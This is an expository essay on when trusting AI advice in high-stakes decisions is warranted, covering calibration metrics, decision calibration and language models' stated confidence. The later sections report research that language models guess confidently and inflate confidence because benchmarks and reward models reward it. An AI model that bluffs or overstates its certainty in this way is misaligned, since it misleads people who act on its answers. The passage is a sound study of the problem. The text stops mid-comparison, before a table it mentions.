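# Calibration, up-to-date information and personal fit as conditions for trusting AI in high-stakes decisions

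## What it means to trust an AI adviser when the stakes are high

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, a recommendation or an answer to use in a decision. Some systems also carry out the decision. Hospitals, banks and courts used such software well before chatbots existed, usually to produce a risk score for one narrow task. People now ask a single assistant about a drug dose, a lease, a pension or a ballot measure. These assistants are built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary prose. A decision is high-stakes when a wrong answer does serious harm, and many of these questions involve such decisions. The person asking often cannot check the answer before acting on it, so they have to decide whether to trust it.

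The same problem arose earlier in cockpits and control rooms, and *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases where people trusted machines too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in control while it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators refused to use automated controllers and lost any benefit the machines could have brought. Human-factors researchers call the crews' overreliance misuse and the mill operators' refusal disuse.

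### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. For them, trust is the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may doubt the machine but use it anyway because of overwork. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is closer to action. From here on, trust is used in that sense, to mean willingness to rely on a system while exposed to harm if it fails. Reliance means acting on the system's output, whatever one feels about the system.

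*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) argues that there is no trust where a user perceives no risk, so an experiment that asks people whether they "trust" a model on a trivial task measures something else. The paper adds that people always trust a system to do something in particular, such as classify a scan correctly or keep data private, and calls this a contract. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, regardless of what anyone believes. Trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test for this, the paper proposes measuring users' trust, secretly making the system better or worse, and then measuring trust again. If trust does not change, it came from something else, perhaps a polished interface.

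"Calibration" has two meanings here. Lee and See use it for trust calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, which is a property of the user. In statistics and machine learning, it is a property of the system, whose stated confidence should match how often it is right. For example, 95% of the answers a calibrated system gives with 95% confidence are right. Users can still ignore or misread that confidence figure. They also do not find the right level of trust by themselves. In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance to an assistant's real reliability only when the experimenters told them the right answers.

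### A prescription, and an argument in four premises

Suppose a physician asks an AI system whether to renew a patient's blood-pressure prescription. The system recommends renewal and states 95% confidence. The guideline behind that recommendation may have been replaced since the model was trained. The system may also lack the patient's latest kidney results, which matter because some common blood-pressure drugs should be reduced or stopped when kidney function falls.

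One answer runs through four premises.

1. Relying on the system is justified when the expected result of doing so beats that of the available alternative.
2. The system's stated confidence can serve as the probability in that comparison only if it is calibrated for cases like this one.
3. It is calibrated for such cases only if the information behind it is current.
4. It is calibrated for such cases only if the description of the case includes the facts that matter about this person.

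If all four premises hold, the physician can take the 95% at face value only after settling the questions about the guideline and the kidneys. The argument doesn't rule out other reasons to rely on the system. A hospital that had audited it on thousands of its own renewals might reasonably follow it even if its answers came with no confidence figure. The last three premises restrict only the use of the stated number, and they matter only if premise 1 is right about what that number is for.

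### Judging reliance by its expected result

Premise 1 departs from how researchers usually score reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three scoring methods. Ten studies scored final decisions, counting following wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. Ten others measured whether people who initially disagreed with the machine switched to correct advice or held out against incorrect advice. Two measured whether the machine's influence had helped or hurt. Raees and Papangelis also conclude that users' own trust ratings do not show whether they rely on a system appropriately.

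All three methods score a person's decision against the truth, which the person did not know at the time. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast. The choice should be judged by whether it was the best one given the forecast and how bad it would be to get wet, so a dry day does not show that it was a mistake. On this view, appropriate reliance means following a system when doing so is expected to improve the decision, and not otherwise. Over-reliance means following it more often than that, and under-reliance means following it less often.

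Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They were responding to a contradiction in how reliance is usually scored. A person who does better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI alone, has presumably used the AI too little. Yet under the usual scoring, the loss often counts as over-reliance because it is traced to bad advice the person accepted.

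The framework considers only the cases in which the human and the AI recommend different things, and defines the reliance level as the share of those cases in which the decision-maker follows the AI. The baseline, $R_0$, is the expected score from always following whichever of the two is better on average. The benchmark, $R$, is the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees both recommendations and the details of each case, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. The appropriate reliance level is this rational decision-maker's reliance level. The difference $\Delta = R - R_0$ is the most that combining the two recommendations can add to the baseline score.

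Suppose the physician and the AI disagree on 20 renewals, and each right decision scores one point. The AI is right in nine of the ten cases where the kidney results are on file, and in three of the ten where they are missing. Since the choice is to renew or not, the physician is right whenever the AI is wrong. Always following the AI scores 12 and never following it scores 8, so the baseline is the higher score, 12. The rational decision-maker follows the AI when the results are on file and the physician when they are missing, which scores 9 + 7 = 16. This means following the AI in half the cases, so the appropriate reliance level is 50%, and $\Delta$ is 16 − 12 = 4.

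A physician who follows the AI every time scores 12 and forgoes all four points through over-reliance. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss, defined as $(R - R^m)/\Delta$, where $R^m$ is the best score anyone could reach at that person's reliance level. A physician who follows the AI in ten cases picked at random has the right reliance level but an expected score of 10, which is worse than following the AI every time. The shortfall from $R^m$ comes from following the AI in the wrong cases and is called discrimination loss, $(R^m - B)/\Delta$, where $B$ is the person's actual score.

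This distinction changes how one interprets experiments. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance. People did follow the AI more often than was optimal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. So knowing how accurate a system is overall is of limited help to a user. Premise 1 requires a comparison in the case at hand, so a confidence figure attached to each answer would be very useful if users could trust it.

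The framework offers only two options, the human's recommendation or the machine's, and Guo and colleagues concede that this will not suit every real decision. The physician considering the prescription could also order a kidney test and decide next week. The "available alternative" in premise 1 therefore has to mean the best alternative, including delay and further inquiry. If the test is cheap and a wrong renewal would be dangerous, even a well-calibrated 95% may not be enough to justify renewing the prescription today.

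### When the decision itself is unsettled

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think the problem is more fundamental than a missing option. They describe a hiker at a fork in an unfamiliar trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. A decision-support tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. But that path has no trees, and the hiker, without shelter from the rain, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was right that the path was shorter, and the hiker was right to believe it, but that doesn't establish whether taking the path was a good decision.

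Benk and Sokol explain that decisions come in layers. Choosing a path is a first-order decision. Deciding how to choose it is a second-order decision. Consulting a tool is only one way to do that, and the hiker might instead wait for the fog to lift, climb to higher ground, turn back or call someone with more experience. A further layer, above both, concerns what the hiker is trying to achieve and which options exist. Trust calibration deals with whether to delegate the choice of path, and Benk and Sokol think researchers have treated this as the whole problem.

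They connect the complaint to the distinction Leonard Savage, the founder of Bayesian decision theory, drew between small and large worlds. In a small world, the decision-maker can list the possible states, actions and consequences in advance. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the difference through two proverbs Savage used. In a small world one can always look before one leaps, whereas a large world has bridges one cannot cross until one comes to them. Savage did not mean his theory for large worlds, and Binmore (2017) recalls in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called applying it there "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous".

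Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration requires a "small world", in which the goals and options are given, there is a correct answer against which to judge the system, and the benchmark stays fixed. But talking to an AI may change what a person wants, and so change the benchmark. They make the same criticism of the framework by Guo and colleagues, which assumes known payoffs and an optimal benchmark, and so works only after someone has defined the decision.

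The hiking story seems to support a weaker conclusion than that. A decision theorist would say that the tool minimised distance while the hiker cared about arriving unhurt, and that the calculation must use the hiker's payoff. If the payoff includes shelter and the options include waiting, the left path may well come out worse in the ordinary comparison. Jacovi and colleagues' terms lead to the same diagnosis, that the hiker had warranted trust in a contract about distance and mistook it for a contract about safety. That mistake is serious, and likely with medical advice too, but it is a mistake in applying premise 1.

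Hullman and colleagues also defend rational benchmarks as a standard for judging decisions, not a description of how people think. Without a standard, they argue, researchers cannot justify calling a decision bad. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, they found only 10 that had given participants enough information to work out the best response in at least one condition. They add that anyone who rejects expected payoff as the standard should defend a replacement with equal rigour. Benk and Sokol have not yet done so. They would judge the decision process by how well it represents the person's goals and whether the strategy suited the problem, but they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's decision a success on those grounds.

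Their objection still applies, but only where the person cannot yet say what the payoff is. One can always try to put such a case into the standard form by treating the person's future preferences, or the options they have not thought of, as further unknown facts. Bradley and Drechsler argue in *Types of Uncertainty* that this makes the uncertainty about facts far more severe. One can still write down the sum, but nobody has good numbers to put in it.

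Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, address cases without a known right answer by testing how far a recommendation holds up as the question changes. They first repeat the question, then reword it without altering the decision, then make the situation more specific, and finally move to broader or related situations. A recommendation that flips under repetition or rewording gets no warrant. One that flips only when the situation becomes more specific gets conditional warrant, and those that hold up beyond that get basic or strong warrant. Across seven models, independent human judges agreed more with recommendations that had stronger warrant, and this relationship was statistically significant for six of the models. The grades also provided information that the models' stated confidence did not.

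The procedure might help with the prescription. If adding "the patient's kidney function has fallen" to the question changes the advice, the physician learns that renewal depends on a fact nobody has checked. The procedure would help less with the guideline, because a model that has learned a superseded rule may repeat it in every variation of the question. Agreement among human judges doesn't prove the answer correct either, since they may have learned the same rule.

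A routine renewal is close to a small world. The options are few, other physicians have faced the same choice many times, and the outcomes show up in blood-pressure readings and hospital admissions. Premise 1 fits it well, provided that the payoff is the patient's and the options include testing first. But a woman of 85 whom the drug makes dizzy has to weigh a lower risk of stroke against the fear of falling and losing her independence, and she may not know how she feels about that until she has talked it over. An AI could help her and her physician think it through, as Benk and Sokol would like it to. Its 95% would still apply only to a narrower question, such as whether the guideline supports renewal. Until she has decided what she wants from the treatment, there is no expected result to compare under premise 1.

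## What calibration is, and whether trust requires it

Before using the system's 95%, the physician needs to know what the figure promises. If the system is calibrated, its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Formally, for every confidence level $p$ it states,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p.$$

The vertical bar means "among the cases with". The definition also covers systems that predict an event, such as kidney disease, if "correct" is replaced with "the event happens". Calibration describes groups of cases, so one wrong answer given with 95% confidence doesn't show that a system is miscalibrated, since about one in twenty such answers should be wrong.

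### Reliability diagrams and the trouble with bins

To check calibration, researchers collect many cases with known outcomes and sort them into bins by stated confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. A reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with the average stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of predictions that were right on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident system's lie below it.

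The usual summary of the diagram is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It averages the gaps between the points and the diagonal, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of cases in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of cases, $\bar{y}_m$ is the share of cases in the bin that were right, and $\bar{p}_m$ is their average stated confidence. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, prefers the name "estimated calibration error" because the figure comes from a sample.

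The ECE can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Gopalan and Hu (2025) describe such a case in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. A model gives a 49% chance to a hundred cases in which the event never happens, and 51% to a hundred in which it always happens. With ten equal bins, the border at 50% separates the two groups, and each is off by 49 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.49. With nine equal bins, all 200 cases fall into the middle one, where the average forecast is 50% and the event happens half the time, so the ECE is zero. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents a tool for inspecting reliability diagrams, notes that overconfident and underconfident predictions commonly offset each other within a bin. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes another review's warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", whether on purpose or not.

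Collecting more data does not always solve the problem. A model that can output any number between 0 and 1 may never give the same number twice, which leaves no group of identical forecasts to calculate a frequency from. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof that, without assumptions about the data, any method of estimating the ECE will be badly wrong for some distribution, however large the sample.

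Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure without bins. It sorts the cases by stated confidence, takes each case's error (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the forecast), multiplies the errors of neighbouring cases and averages the products. If the model is calibrated, the errors at each confidence level average zero and one case's error doesn't help predict its neighbour's, so the products also average zero. If the model is off in the same direction for both neighbours, the products average more than zero. In the example with 49% and 51%, the measure comes out near 0.24, the square of 0.49. It can miss miscalibration that swings up and down erratically as confidence rises, but they expect that to be rare with standard models.

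### Scoring forecasts so that honesty pays

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Calculating it does not require grouping the predictions into bins.

It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain is $q$ but announces $r$. The expected score is

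$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is smallest when $r = q$. Some other reasonable-looking scores reward exaggeration. If the score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, with lower scores being better, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects to score 0.42 by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%. Under the Brier score, the same forecaster expects 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so the honest forecast has the better expected score.

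In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the Brier score into three parts. Group the cases by the forecast they received, so that $n_k$ cases received forecast $p_k$ and the event happened in a share $o_k$ of them. Let $\bar{o}$ be the share of all cases in which it happened. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

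The reliability term measures miscalibration, so despite its name a smaller value is better. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate cases where the event is common from those where it is rare. Uncertainty depends only on the cases, so it is the same for every forecaster. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this three-part split to proper scores in general.

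Suppose a clinic is missing the latest kidney results for 400 patients on a blood-pressure drug, and 120 of them have reduced kidney function. The overall rate is 0.3, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Forecaster A gives every patient a 30% chance of reduced function. That matches the overall rate, so the reliability term is zero. But A doesn't distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, so the resolution term is also zero, and A's Brier score is 0.21.

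Forecaster B gives 300 patients a 10% chance of reduced function, and 30 of them have it. B gives the other 100 patients a 90% chance, and 90 of them have it. Both forecasts match the observed frequencies, so the reliability term is again zero. Resolution is (300 × 0.2² + 100 × 0.6²)/400 = 0.12, and B's score is 0 − 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.09.

### Why calibration is not enough

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B helps the clinic decide. Suppose the clinic can either renew a prescription now or hold it until the patient has had a kidney test. Holding a prescription needlessly does one unit of harm, and renewing one for a patient with reduced kidney function does four. Holding is then better whenever the chance of reduced function is above 20%. With A's forecasts, the clinic holds all 400 prescriptions, 280 of them needlessly, which does 280 units of harm. It would have made the same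 decisions knowing only the overall rate. With B's forecasts, it holds 100 prescriptions, ten of them needlessly, and renews 300, 30 of them for patients with reduced function. The total harm is 10 + 120 = 130 units.

A lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens. For a system that answers questions, this means being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports datasets on which an AI was about equally confident whether it was right or wrong, and notes that this can happen even when a model is well calibrated on average.

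A well-calibrated model can still have poor discrimination, meaning that its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well. Discarding its low-confidence answers to remove errors then also discards many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) works through a scenario with a well-calibrated language model that is wrong 25% of the time. To get the error rate down to 5%, the model has to withhold more than half of its correct answers.

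The other limitation is that calibration is an average over everyone who receives the same figure. Suppose 50 of the 300 patients to whom B gives 10% regularly take a painkiller that can harm the kidneys, and 20 of those 50 have reduced function. Their real rate is 40%, and the rate among the other 250 is 4%. B is still perfectly calibrated, but the clinic renews the 50 patients' prescriptions when it should have held them. Calibration within subgroups is a stricter standard meant to catch such cases. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, caution that a software provider's calibration guarantee is made to a hospital that treats many patients. The hospital cannot pass it on to each patient as a promise about their own case.

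Two calibrated forecasters can therefore give the same patient very different figures. Forecaster A may put a patient's chance at 30% and forecaster B at 90% without either being miscalibrated, because they have sorted the patients into different groups and each figure is correct for its group. So a calibrated 95% is the share of right answers among the cases the system treats as similar, not a unique probability that this renewal is right.

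### What calibration gives a decision-maker

Gopalan and Hu state a theorem that gives the main reason for the physician to care about calibration. If forecasts are calibrated, a person who treats them as true probabilities and picks the action with the best expected payoff does at least as well as they would with any other rule that uses only the forecasts, whatever the decision and its payoffs. Conversely, if treating the forecasts as true probabilities is the best rule for every decision, the forecasts are calibrated.

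If the forecasts are calibrated, the event happens in exactly 10% of the cases with a forecast of 10%. The average payoff of each action across those cases is then the one a person would calculate from the forecast, so the action with the highest calculated payoff is the best one for that group. The same is true for every other forecast value. This applies only when a person has nothing but the forecasts to go on. A physician who also knows about the painkiller can do better than B's forecasts alone allow.

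Forecaster C sorts the patients exactly as B does but is overconfident, giving 1% where B gives 10% and 99% where B gives 90%. This miscalibration raises the reliability term from zero to 0.0081 and the Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.098, which is still much better than A's 0.21. If the loss from a harmful renewal is four units, the clinic makes the same choices with C as with B, because 1% and 10% are both below the 20% at which it starts holding prescriptions. If the loss is 19 units, holding becomes the better choice above 5%, so the clinic should hold prescriptions for the patients B puts at 10%, but it would renew them if it relied on C's 1%.

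| Forecaster | Brier score | Total cost if a harmful renewal costs 4 | Total cost if it costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 30%) | 0.21 | 280 | 280 |
| B (10% or 90%) | 0.09 | 130 | 280 |
| C (1% or 99%) | 0.098 | 130 | 580 |

At the higher stakes, the clinic that believes C renews 300 prescriptions, 30 of which do serious harm. It would have done better with A's useless forecasts, because it would have tested everyone.

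Gopalan and Hu describe a measure built on this kind of loss, called the calibration decision loss. It is the most that anyone could lose, in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, by acting on the forecasts as given instead of correcting them first. It always lies between the square of the true ECE and twice the true ECE. A small ECE therefore limits the loss, but only relative to the range of the payoffs. When the worst outcome is a death, even a small fraction of that range may be too much.

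Unfortunately, nobody can estimate the ECE reliably without assumptions. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) examines an alternative that researchers can estimate, the distance from a model to the nearest perfectly calibrated one. But a model can score well on this measure and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose that, in 400 cases, a model gives 74% to the 300 where the event happens and 76% to the 100 where it does not. A constant forecast of 75% would be perfectly calibrated, and the model is only one percentage point away from it. Yet a person who acts at 75% or above would act only in the 100 cases where the event does not happen.

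Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure called cutoff calibration error, based on how clinicians use risk scores. A doctor seldom needs to tell a 73% risk from a 74% risk but does need to know whether a patient is above the 80% threshold for immediate attention. To calculate the measure, researchers add together the positive and negative errors within each interval of forecasts and divide by the total number of cases. The cutoff calibration error is the largest result across all intervals. In the example with 74% and 76% it is about 0.2, which is large enough to reveal the problem. Researchers can estimate it from data, and a low value guarantees that no rule of the form "act above some level" would do much better than taking the forecasts at face value. More unusual rules might still do better, such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%, but Rossellini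 and colleagues see no reason to judge forecasts by rules that nobody would use.

### Decision calibration

A program that sorts skin lesions into seven conditions gives each patient seven probabilities, one for each condition. The program is fully calibrated if, among all patients who receive the same seven probabilities, the conditions occur in those proportions. This is hard to check because hardly any two patients will receive the same seven probabilities, and the data needed grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

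Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker requirement, decision calibration, which considers only the decisions people will make with the forecasts. It begins with a set of loss functions, each of which states the cost of every available action under every outcome. Each loss function has its own decision rule, which picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast. The forecasts $\hat{p}$ are decision-calibrated for the set if, for every loss function $\ell$ and every rule $\delta$ that uses the same actions,

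$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat{Y}, \delta(\hat{p}))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat{p}))\big].$$

$\hat{Y}$ is an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast, and $Y$ is the real outcome. The left side is the average loss a hospital would calculate in advance, and the right side is the loss it would actually suffer.

A hospital whose loss function is in the set can therefore predict its losses correctly. It also cannot do better by switching to another rule in the set, because the calculated losses are correct for all of these rules, so the rule with the lowest calculated loss also has the lowest real loss. This property made full calibration valuable, and achieving it now requires far less data. If people choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed grow only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes.

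Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on a skin-lesion classifier with about 90% accuracy. A hospital using it to decide whether to treat patients would generally have suffered much larger losses than the forecasts implied. They corrected the forecasts step by step. At each step, they looked for the way of dividing the forecasts among actions that revealed the largest average errors, then removed those errors. Afterwards, the predicted and actual losses almost matched. The decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that the hospital would know what losses to expect.

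The guarantee compares a rule only with others in the set. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) strengthened it by considering a cautious person who knows only which calibration guarantee the forecasts satisfy and wants the best result in the worst situation compatible with it. Under decision calibration, the best policy is to act as if the forecasts were correct, just as under full calibration. Under weaker guarantees, the person should generally replace the forecast with a more pessimistic one and act on that. With no guarantee, the person should ignore the forecast and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

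Chatbots usually come with confidence calibration, which is weaker than decision calibration for the choice at hand. Confidence calibration means, for example, that 95% of the answers a system gives with 95% confidence are right. Zhao and colleagues prove that this amounts to decision calibration for one kind of decision, in which a person either accepts the answer or says "I don't know", and all wrong answers are equally bad. The physician's decision is different, because wrongly renewing a drug and wrongly stopping it do different harm. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations with 95% confidence, 500 to renew and 500 to stop. If 455 of the recommendations to renew and 495 of the recommendations to stop are right, then 95% are right overall, but only 91% of the recommendations to renew are right.

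### Relying on a system that is not calibrated

Premise 2 made calibration a condition for using the stated confidence. Three kinds of case suggest that people can often do without it.

A laboratory instrument that is right 999 times in 1,000 but attaches 90% confidence to every result is badly calibrated, yet a laboratory that has audited it would be foolish to stop using it for that reason. The laboratory can replace the 90% with 99.9% from its own records, but that figure has to match how often the instrument is right on samples like the present one. The laboratory still needs an accurate probability, though the instrument doesn't have to supply it.

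Some outputs are easy to check. If a program gives two factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to verify the answer. The program's confidence matters only for deciding whether the check is worth the effort, and a rough estimate is enough when checking is easy. But the check has to settle the question that matters. A physician can quickly confirm that the guideline an assistant cites exists and is described accurately, though this will not reveal whether a newer guideline has replaced it.

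Finally, people may use a tool only to rank cases. Suppose the clinic's nurse has time to phone 100 of the 400 patients. Forecasters B and C produce the same list, though one is calibrated and the other is not. The standard measure of ranking, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with reduced function gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. B and C both have an AUROC of 0.86, while the perfectly calibrated A has 0.5, which is no better than chance. But to decide whether to pay for a second nurse, the clinic has to know how many of the next hundred patients are likely to need help, and it can't work that out from a ranking alone.

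The philosophy paper *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's probabilities instead of one's own. A stricter and more familiar principle, Reflection, says that on learning the expert's probability, one should adopt exactly that number. The online essay *Local Trust* shows with an example that, on a limited question such as tomorrow's weather, one can defer in the first sense without following Reflection.

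When a forecaster, Alice, gives rain a 100% or 0% chance, she is always right. When she says 25%, it rains 25% of the time, but when she says 75%, it rains only 70% of the time. In a typical 15 days she says 100% once, 75% five times, 25% six times and 0% three times, and it rains on 40% of days overall. A bet that pays $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it does not is worth accepting only when the chance of rain is above 72%. Someone who knows only the overall rate declines every time and makes nothing. Alice accepts on the six days when she says 75% or 100%. She can expect to lose $10 in total on the five 75% days and win $28 on the 100% day, for a gain of $18. Someone who hears her forecasts and corrects the 75% to 70% bets only on the 100% day and makes $28.

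Alice is therefore worth deferring to even though she is miscalibrated, and the essay explains that this holds for bets on rain at any stakes. It can make sense to prefer a miscalibrated adviser's judgement to one's own. But taking the adviser's figure at face value may not be the best choice, and a person who knows how it errs can gain by correcting it. Few users of an AI system know enough about its errors to do this.

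Premise 2 should therefore be weaker. *When a person acts on the stated confidence at face value, and has neither a decisive check nor an error rate established in some other way, the confidence must be accurate enough in cases like this one to favour the same action as the true frequencies would.* For a choice between two actions, the stated figure and the true frequency must fall on the same side of the threshold at which the better action changes. Forecaster C meets this condition when the threshold is 20% but not when it is 5%.

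A hospital that knows its own decision can test for exactly this, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant cannot, because its users face different decisions with different payoffs. Only fully calibrated forecasts are safe for all of them to take at face value, by the converse half of Gopalan and Hu's theorem. The narrower premise also relaxes the requirement less as the stakes rise. When one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, the probability at which the better action changes is close to 0% or 100%, where an error of a few percentage points can reverse the decision. C's 1% forecast was only nine percentage points too low, but it led the clinic to expect three harmful renewals among 300 patients when there were thirty.

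## How well language models judge their own chance of being right

A conventional risk score for kidney disease gets its probability from a formula fitted to patients' records. The source of the 95% that a chatbot attaches to its advice about a prescription is less obvious, because a language model produces text and there are several ways to get a probability from it. These methods can give different figures for the same answer.

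### Where the figure comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat the probability of "A" or "B" as the model's confidence. For a longer answer, they can average the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Neither method requires asking the model further questions, but many companies do not give users access to these probabilities. The average also depends on wording, so a correct answer that is phrased unusually can get a low average.

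Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Any one of those answers might have seemed reliable on its own, but their disagreement shows that the model was guessing.

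The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. The model replies with a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident", and this is usually the estimate that chatbot users see. The reply is also generated text, so it may not reflect how often the model is right. The model may be copying the way people express confidence.

### How training distorts it

Developers first train a model to predict a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Training minimises the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to a text $x$ from the collection. Kalai and colleagues explain why this favours calibration. If the model gives too much total probability to the texts it considers likely, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would reduce the average, so training pushes the model in that direction until no such rescaling helps.

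A calibrated model can still write falsehoods. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it should spread its probability over the whole year, and any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Calibration tends to suffer in the later training that turns the text predictor into an assistant. In 2023, OpenAI published charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and less well calibrated afterwards.

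Researchers looking for the cause of models' overconfidence first examined preference training, which rewards the kind of answers that people rate highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarises that work. One group found that the programs used to score answers during training tended to give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they were right. Another found that optimising for the preferred answer led models to neglect alternatives that might be correct.

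Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared pretrained and assistant versions of six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. The training that turned the pretrained models into assistants raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13, from about 0.06. Putting the question in a chat format added almost 0.03 to the ECE. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the user supplied it, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the measure of confidence.

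Kalai and colleagues argue that a more general cause is the tests that developers try to do well on. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would therefore score 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so it scores better by always guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but might still have scored "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts. *Nature* published a version of the argument in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

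Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions of existing tests and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 50% a wrong answer costs one point, at 75% three (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three) and at 90% nine.

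The argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence figures. A model could guess at every question and still report 30% confidence when it has a 30% chance of being right. But a test that ignores the reported figure gives developers no reason to keep it accurate and doesn't penalize a confident tone.

### Testing stated confidence

By 2026 some models that had gone through this later training were fairly good at stating how likely they were to be right. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in July on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions were divided equally among four kinds: physical puzzles, exact arithmetic, recalling a specific word from a well-known book, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a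 certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that its answer was right.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. A single human volunteer scored 0.105. The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question, so this score is a weak basis for comparing models with people.

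The comparison with the guesser is harsher on the models than it looks. A guesser who is right a quarter of the time gets a fairly low Brier score by always stating 25%. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.24, though it is just as well calibrated and far more useful. A fairer baseline for each model is the score it would get by always stating its own overall accuracy. That score equals the accuracy multiplied by one minus the accuracy. The table gives this baseline for the two best models, the volunteer and the five models that did worse than the guesser.

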